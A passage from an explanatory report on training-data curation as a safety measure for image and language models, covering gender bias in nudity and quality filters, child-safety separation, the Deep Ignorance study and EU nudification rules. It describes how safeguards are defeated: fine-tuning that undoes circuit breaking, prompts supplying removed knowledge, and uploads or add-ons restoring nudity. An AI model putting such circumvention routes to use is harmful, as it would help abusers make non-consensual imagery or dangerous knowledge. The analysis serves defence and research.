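| Male genitals | 7 | 2 | −71% |
| All parts counted, including feet and armpits | 743 | 586 | −21% |

*Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports a similar comparison, in which the count for exposed female breasts fell from 295 in version 1.4 to 154 in version 2.1 on one set of prompts, and from 1,389 to 685 on another. The count for male breasts fell from 21 to 12 on the first set but rose from 8 to 110 on the second. Version 2.1 therefore showed a third to a half fewer exposed female breasts than version 1.4, with no consistent change for men. One would expect this from a filter that mostly removes sexual images of women.

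But the counts are rough. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports only 75–78% accuracy for a detector with the same categories, and the software often mistakes male bodies for female ones. Version 2.1 also had a new text encoder, so the filter may not have caused all of the difference.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) concludes from version 2.1's output that filtering a data set is not enough to remove nudity. That output is weak evidence about strict filtering, because 2.1's final training used a very lenient cutoff. The result for version 2.0 is stronger evidence. Even a strict cutoff lets a nude picture through if the detector gives it a low score, and paintings are one likely source of such errors. In a test of three detectors for *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, only three of 54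 works by Amedeo Modigliani in a collection of artistic nudes were rated unsafe by all three.

### Filters for quality

Safety filters often remove less data than filters with other purposes. OpenAI's safety filters removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's data, but the company also removed almost a quarter of it as near-duplicates and did not report who was in those pictures. Public web collections lose even more to quality filters. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of CommonPool, examined the most common kind of quality filter. The developer uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture and keeps only the pairs above a certain score. LAION built LAION-400M and LAION-5B this way.

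The team applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the best-scoring 30%. To see whom this affected, the team ran face analysis software on 11,000 images that each showed a single face. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after, so women's share of the faces fell from 41% to 38%.

The filter's effect depended on age. Among the youngest people, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often. Above the age of 20, male faces were more common and passed more often, and the filter was especially likely to remove older women. Audits had already found that the women in other collections are younger than the men, and the filter strengthened this pattern.

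Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with words for Asian and Latino people passed more often when they also mentioned a woman than when they mentioned a man. Hong and colleagues connect this with sexualised stereotypes of Asian and Latina women. Pictures classified as showing Black people passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian people, so the filter did not favour the majority in every respect.

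These differences don't prove that CLIP responds to people's sex or race. Captions may instead be more accurate on websites that show one group than on websites that show another. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data gets fewer images of older women.

The quality filter was also poor at removing sexual material, though it was not designed to do so. CommonPool had already gone through a separate safety filter, yet about 1% of a sample of 400,000 pairs came from websites in categories such as pornography, violence and extremism. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 130 million such pairs, and about 33 million of them would pass the quality filter. Not all of these are explicit. The team read the captions of roughly 4,000 pairs from such websites and found 211 that were sexually explicit, of which only 11 had passed. But a data set can lose many ordinary pictures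 of older women and still keep some of the material that developers most want to remove.

Another quality filter seems to favour women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the program behind LAION's aesthetic score. Images whose captions mention women were more likely to score at least 6.5, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to score below that. Images whose captions mention Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also did better than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. Stable Diffusion 2's developers required a score of only 4.5, so the effect on that model may have been different.

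Developers usually apply several filters in a row, and their effects multiply. If k is the share of a group's pictures that a filter keeps, then after two filters

women per man = original women per man × (k_w1 ÷ k_m1) × (k_w2 ÷ k_m2)

Suppose a data set starts with equal numbers of women and men. A quality filter keeps 25% of the women and 29% of the men, roughly as in CommonPool. A safety filter then keeps 86% of the remaining women and 94% of the remaining men, as OpenAI's word counts suggest, leaving 79 women for every 100 men. A third filter that keeps more pictures of women than of men could partly reverse this imbalance, so an audit of a single filter may not predict the makeup of the final data.

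Text filters have a similar problem. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares methods for removing harmful material from the data used to train language models. Every filter based on fixed rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Some quality filters affected men more, but they did not necessarily remove harmful text.

### Why removing sexual images also removes women

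OpenAI's two explanations lead to different conclusions about what a filter costs and what it achieves. The share of a group's pictures that a filter removes is

removal rate = s × r + (1 − s) × f

where s is the share of the group's pictures that are sexual, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless pictures that it removes by mistake.

Suppose that a filter catches every sexual picture and removes 14% of all pictures of women and 6% of all pictures of men. Two very different situations fit these numbers:

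| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **If the data differ:** share of pictures that are sexual | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Harmless pictures removed by mistake | 5% | 5% |
| **If the classifier is biased:** share of pictures that are sexual | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless pictures removed by mistake | 13.1% | 5.1% |

A filter may remove more images of women because more of the sexual images in the data show women. In that case, the extra images it removes are the ones that would teach a model to make sexual images of women. If the classifier is biased instead, the extra images are harmless, and removing them makes women rarer in the data without making anyone safer.

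There is some evidence for both causes. Prabhu and Birhane's audit of ImageNet supports the first, since young women dominated the most sexual classes. For the second, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites earlier work showing that detectors of sexual content tend to flag more images of women than of men as suggestive. Most of the images that OpenAI removed did not break its rules, so mistakes probably accounted for a good part of the loss. The two causes are also connected, because a classifier trained on sexual pictures that mostly show women may learn to treat the presence of a woman as evidence of sexual content.

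A developer could find out which cause matters more by having people label a random sample of the removed pictures of each sex. If many of the women in the sample were only swimming, dancing or breastfeeding, a better classifier could keep those pictures without reducing safety. OpenAI tried to do this with narrower filters for DALL·E 3.

A better classifier cannot remove the whole trade-off between preventing fake nudes of women and keeping women in the training data. As the share of sexual images that show women rises, a filter can do more to prevent such fakes, but it also has to remove more images of women. Reweighting can make up for the lost numbers, but it may have side effects. It gives the largest weights to the remaining pictures that most resemble the removed ones, and some of these may show women in swimwear or underwear.

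Reweighting could also test whether the number of women in the data affects this kind of misuse. OpenAI brought the word "woman" back to within 1% of its original frequency without restoring any removed images. If the reweighted model was no better than the filtered one at producing explicit images of women, then that ability depends on the content of the pictures of women in the training data and hardly on their number. OpenAI had both models but did not report this comparison.

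## When data curation works as a safety measure

Developers can curate training data for safety in three ways. They can remove a kind of content, as OpenAI and Stability AI did with sexual images. They can separate two kinds of content that a model might combine into something harmful, even if each is harmless by itself. Or they can rebalance the data so that it represents groups of people more equally. Rebalancing can give the model a new ability, whereas removal and separation aim to take one away.

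### How rebalancing can increase misuse

A model that draws more groups well can also make convincing fakes of more groups. Suppose abusers try to make fake nudes of 10,000 people from a group that is common in the training data and 1,000 people from a rare one, with one attempt per person. The model succeeds 60% of the time for the common group and 20% for the rare one. A developer who wants equal quality could add images of the rare group until both rates are 60%, or remove images of the common group until both are 20%.

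| | Victims in the common group | Victims in the rare group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rebalancing | 6,000 | 200 | 6,200 |
| After adding pictures of the rare group | 6,000 | 600 | 6,600 |
| After dropping pictures of the common group | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |

Both rebalanced models treat the groups equally, but one leads to three times as many victims as the other. A developer who wants a better product will usually rebalance by adding pictures, which is the more harmful choice here. The example overstates the difference because real abusers can try again after a failure.

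Developers can reduce this side effect by choosing which pictures to add. More photographs of a minority's weddings, offices and classrooms would improve the images that most users want to generate. The model would also learn more about the group's faces, skin and hair, which might make fakes somewhat more convincing, but these photographs would add no sexual content to the training data.

Rebalancing is more useful against harm from a model's default output than against harm a user asks for. If a prompt for a picture of a gang mostly produces Black men, adding pictures of gangs with other members to the training data should change that. The added pictures would not stop someone who names the group they want to see.

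### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Child-safety organisations ask developers not to train the same model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. A company could follow this advice and still offer both subjects by training two models, one on data without children and one on data without adult sexual content.

Separation depends on accurate filters, and using two filters is much more effective at removing abuse images than at preventing composition. Suppose one filter finds 95% of the pictures of children and another finds 95% of the sexual images. An abuse image belongs to both categories, so it remains only if both filters miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to one abuse image in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). But one in 20 ordinary pictures of children and one in 20 images of adult sex also remain, and a model can combine what it learns from them.

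Each category also has to have a broad definition. Creţu and colleagues counted drawings, sculptures and partly visible bodies as pictures of children, because a model could otherwise learn a child's shape from a sculpture and the look of skin from photographs of adults.

### Four conditions for removal

Removing content from the training data should prevent misuse if four conditions hold:

1. Software can detect the content reliably.
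2. The developer can remove it without losing much that is useful.
3. The model cannot rebuild it from what remains.
4. People who want to misuse the model cannot cheaply supply it themselves.

Four kinds of content that matter for the abuse of image models meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Easy to detect | Separable from useful content | Hard to rebuild | Hard to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
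| Adult nudity | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Children | Partly | No | No | No |
| Named individuals | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Stereotyped violence | No | No | No | No |

Filters can remove most nudity from training data, but they also remove many harmless pictures, especially of women. A model can still learn a good deal about the body from the remaining pictures, because beach and sports photographs show most of it. They do not show genitals, and the mistakes that Stable Diffusion models made with nude men suggest that a model cannot easily infer these from other pictures. Strict filtering should therefore make explicit fakes less accurate. But pornography is so common online that users can easily train the model on it themselves.

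Children are a harder case for data curation. In Creţu and colleagues' experiments, filters missed some images of children, and filtering also changed how the models drew mothers and playgrounds. Ordinary photographs of children restored most of the models' lost ability to draw children.

To protect named individuals, a developer can delete their names from captions and keep the pictures. The model then loses little except the ability to draw public figures on request. But a simple search for names will miss nicknames and alternative spellings, and the protection fails once an abuser has a few photographs of the person.

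Stereotyped violence meets none of the conditions, because no single picture contains the stereotype. The data associates a group with crime only when that group appears more often than others in pictures such as news photographs of arrests, and a filter that checks one image at a time cannot detect this. A developer could remove all violent images, but the model would then handle war reporting and history lessons poorly, and a racist user could still supply the stereotype in the prompt. Rebalancing the data suits this problem better than filtering it.

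### Removing dangerous knowledge from a language model

The strongest evidence that removing data can work comes from text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid working with dangerous information, they tested the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless subjects, such as virology and laboratory techniques.

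The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and approved almost half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The strict filter therefore probably removed many harmless documents, which was consistent with the team's choice to remove too much rather than too little.

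The standard test of what a model knows has four possible answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general tests did not fall noticeably.

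O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

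The researchers concede that 10,000 training steps is not much for an attacker who already has the equipment and skill to run a hundred. They think good training text would be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. But they do not establish how much text an attacker would need.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

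An uploaded photograph plays a similar role in image editing by giving the model a face that was never in its training data. The consequences are worse for images. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a dangerous text can read it without the model's help. A person with a classmate's portrait, however, still needs a model to turn it into a convincing fake nude.

The team also tried adding deliberately false documents about biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn wrong facts. This wasn't clearly better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

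### Why hacking and human bodies are harder to remove

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its language models, recently tried to remove a different ability, hacking, from a new model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company took cyberattack material out of the training data before release, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model failed twice as many tasks but still solved four out of five. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

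One reason may be that Moonshot started filtering too late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as the previous one and differs mainly in its later training. The base would then already have learned from any cyberattack material in its original data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Hacking skills are also easier to rebuild than biology knowledge, because a model that understands networks and can find bugs in ordinary software has most of what it needs to attack a computer.

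O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as a scientific fact, but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to write toxic text. They suggest this partly in response to other teams' experiments, in which language models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those filtered models and found that the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones.

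A model's knowledge of how human bodies look is more like a general tendency than a scientific fact. Girrbach and colleagues found people in more than a quarter of the images in LAION-400M, so no small set of pictures contains this knowledge. A model is also unlikely to guess the one right answer to a biology question if it has never seen that answer, whereas a fake nude only has to convince people who do not know what the victim looks like undressed. A model can get close by combining a face, a build and a skin tone with what it knows about other bodies.

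Missing material about pathogens is also harder to add than missing material about bodies. Teaching a model about pathogens takes scientific texts and enough expertise to choose them, while pictures of bodies are free and easy to judge at a glance.

This comparison rests on few experiments. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters, and Creţu and colleagues used small image models. No one has filtered images and text under matched conditions. An image model might also resist fine-tuning better if the missing content were rare and precise, such as an obscure extremist symbol. Removing such content might work well, unless users could upload a picture of the symbol.

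### What companies promised and what they report

In April 2024, ten companies agreed to child-safety principles called Safety by Design, according to *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024). Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, wrote the principles with the organisation All Tech Is Human. The first signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, and the image-generation company Invoke joined later.

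The companies promised to avoid training data sources with a known risk of containing abuse or exploitation images, and to find, remove and report any such images in the data they used. They also promised to "address the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the training data for image, video and audio generators. This last promise is vague, since a company could address the risk without removing either kind of material.

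Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' own accounts of their first year, which Thorn did not audit. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI answered by pointing to their existing transparency reports. Some of the other companies described their handling of training data:

| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Google | Filters for abuse images at several stages; found some in training data in 2025 and reported them to the authorities' clearinghouse |
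| Meta | Filters all data sets except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard protections; the policy covers its video generator Movie Gen |
| Metaphysic | Gets its data from film studios, has people review all of it, and separates sexual content from depictions of children |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity, but relies on Black Forest Labs for image generation |
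| OpenAI | Removes abuse images and other harmful content |

Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, was the only one of these companies to describe separating children from sexual content. It said that its detectors for sexual content were around 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age were worse. Its experience suggests that childhood may be harder to detect than sexually explicit conduct, even though it is easier to define. The company's methods would also be difficult to copy, since no company can have people check billions of web images.

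Some of the other statements are weaker than they sound. Meta's exception depends partly on whether a platform publicly says it screens for abuse images. Mistral AI reported checking 100% of its data sets, but this refers to its filter for nudity and similar content. Portnoff and Simpson note that exploitative pictures of children may contain no nudity. No entry in the table gives the number of ordinary or adult sexual pictures that filters removed, or the sex, age or race of the people in them. OpenAI published more about DALL·E 2's filters in 2022 than it told Thorn in 2025.

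Developers of language models have also given few details. O'Brien and colleagues list several that mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none that explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how well the filtering worked.

### The European ban on nudification tools

In the European Union, these promises now exist alongside a legal ban. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, added the ban to the act. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*,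 2026).

The regulation does not require developers to curate their data, and its preamble says that the ban should not stop them from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the rules by offering a system that is intended to make the banned material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatably produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists "data cleaning" as one possible safeguard, along with training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes a system's training among the features that can make the banned output foreseeable, so training can also count against a provider.

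Several details affect who benefits from the ban:

- For images of adults, the preamble restricts it to realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are covered, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would probably be legal under this provision.
- The preamble counts exposed female breasts as intimate parts but not male ones. This means that the same edit to a photograph can be illegal for a woman and legal for a man.
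- Another part of the preamble says that more developers should be allowed to process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. This could help a developer who needs to know people's ethnicity to rebalance a data set, but the regulation treats it as a matter of discrimination and does not connect it with sexual abuse.

The ban's practical effect is still unclear. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

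### Curation and other safeguards for closed-weight models

A company that keeps its weights private can combine curation with refusals, checks on finished pictures and account bans. If the model succeeds in a share r of attempts, and the company's checks block a share b of the successful pictures, an abuser's chance of getting a usable picture per attempt is

p = r × (1 − b)

If the model succeeds 80% of the time and the checks block 90% of the results, each attempt has an 8% chance of getting through, and an abuser needs 12.5 attempts on average. If curation halves the model's success rate, that chance falls to 4% and the average rises to 25. Without any checks, the same curation would raise the average only from 1.25 attempts to 2.5. Curation therefore adds far more attempts when other safeguards are already in place. In practice, the checks may block some kinds of request more often than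 others, so the two effects may not simply multiply.

Many companies will find better checks a more attractive investment than data curation. They can update a filter on finished pictures within days of discovering a new trick, whereas changing the training data requires retraining the model. Checks also let a company distinguish between users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave sensitive scientific knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of that knowledge. An image service could similarly reserve medical nudity for verified hospitals.

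Users can sometimes change a model even when its weights are private. Creţu and colleagues note that some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, and users could upload the pictures that the developer removed. The company can at least inspect the uploads.

### Curation and distribution limits for open-weight models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, users can switch off the checks, so b falls to zero. Curation is one of the few safeguards that remain in the downloaded copy, which is why O'Brien and colleagues consider it promising for open-weight models. Creţu and colleagues argue that, to secure such a model, developers should aim to make restoring a missing ability about as much work as training a new model. Filtered image models fall far short of this standard, since fine-tuning them takes less than an hour.

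It is also uncertain how much these developers must do under European law. The preamble mentions open-source releases, so publishing the weights does not by itself put a system outside the ban. But under the preamble, providers should guard against foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". If fine-tuning counts as a significant modification, a developer who removed nudity from the data might comply even though users can fine-tune the model to produce it, but the developer might have to do more if downloading someone else's add-on does not count.

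Limits on distribution can keep casual users from finding nudification tools. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a tool that offers the first few pictures free and asks only for an email address and an ordinary portrait. Such a tool needs customers, so it depends on search results, app stores and advertisements. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms.

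Sites that host models can also take down altered versions, which works best soon after the upload, before many people have made copies. Takedowns are more useful when the original developer has curated the training data so that the model can't undress people in images without an add-on. Each takedown then makes the ability harder to find, whereas removing add-ons would achieve little if the published model could already do it.
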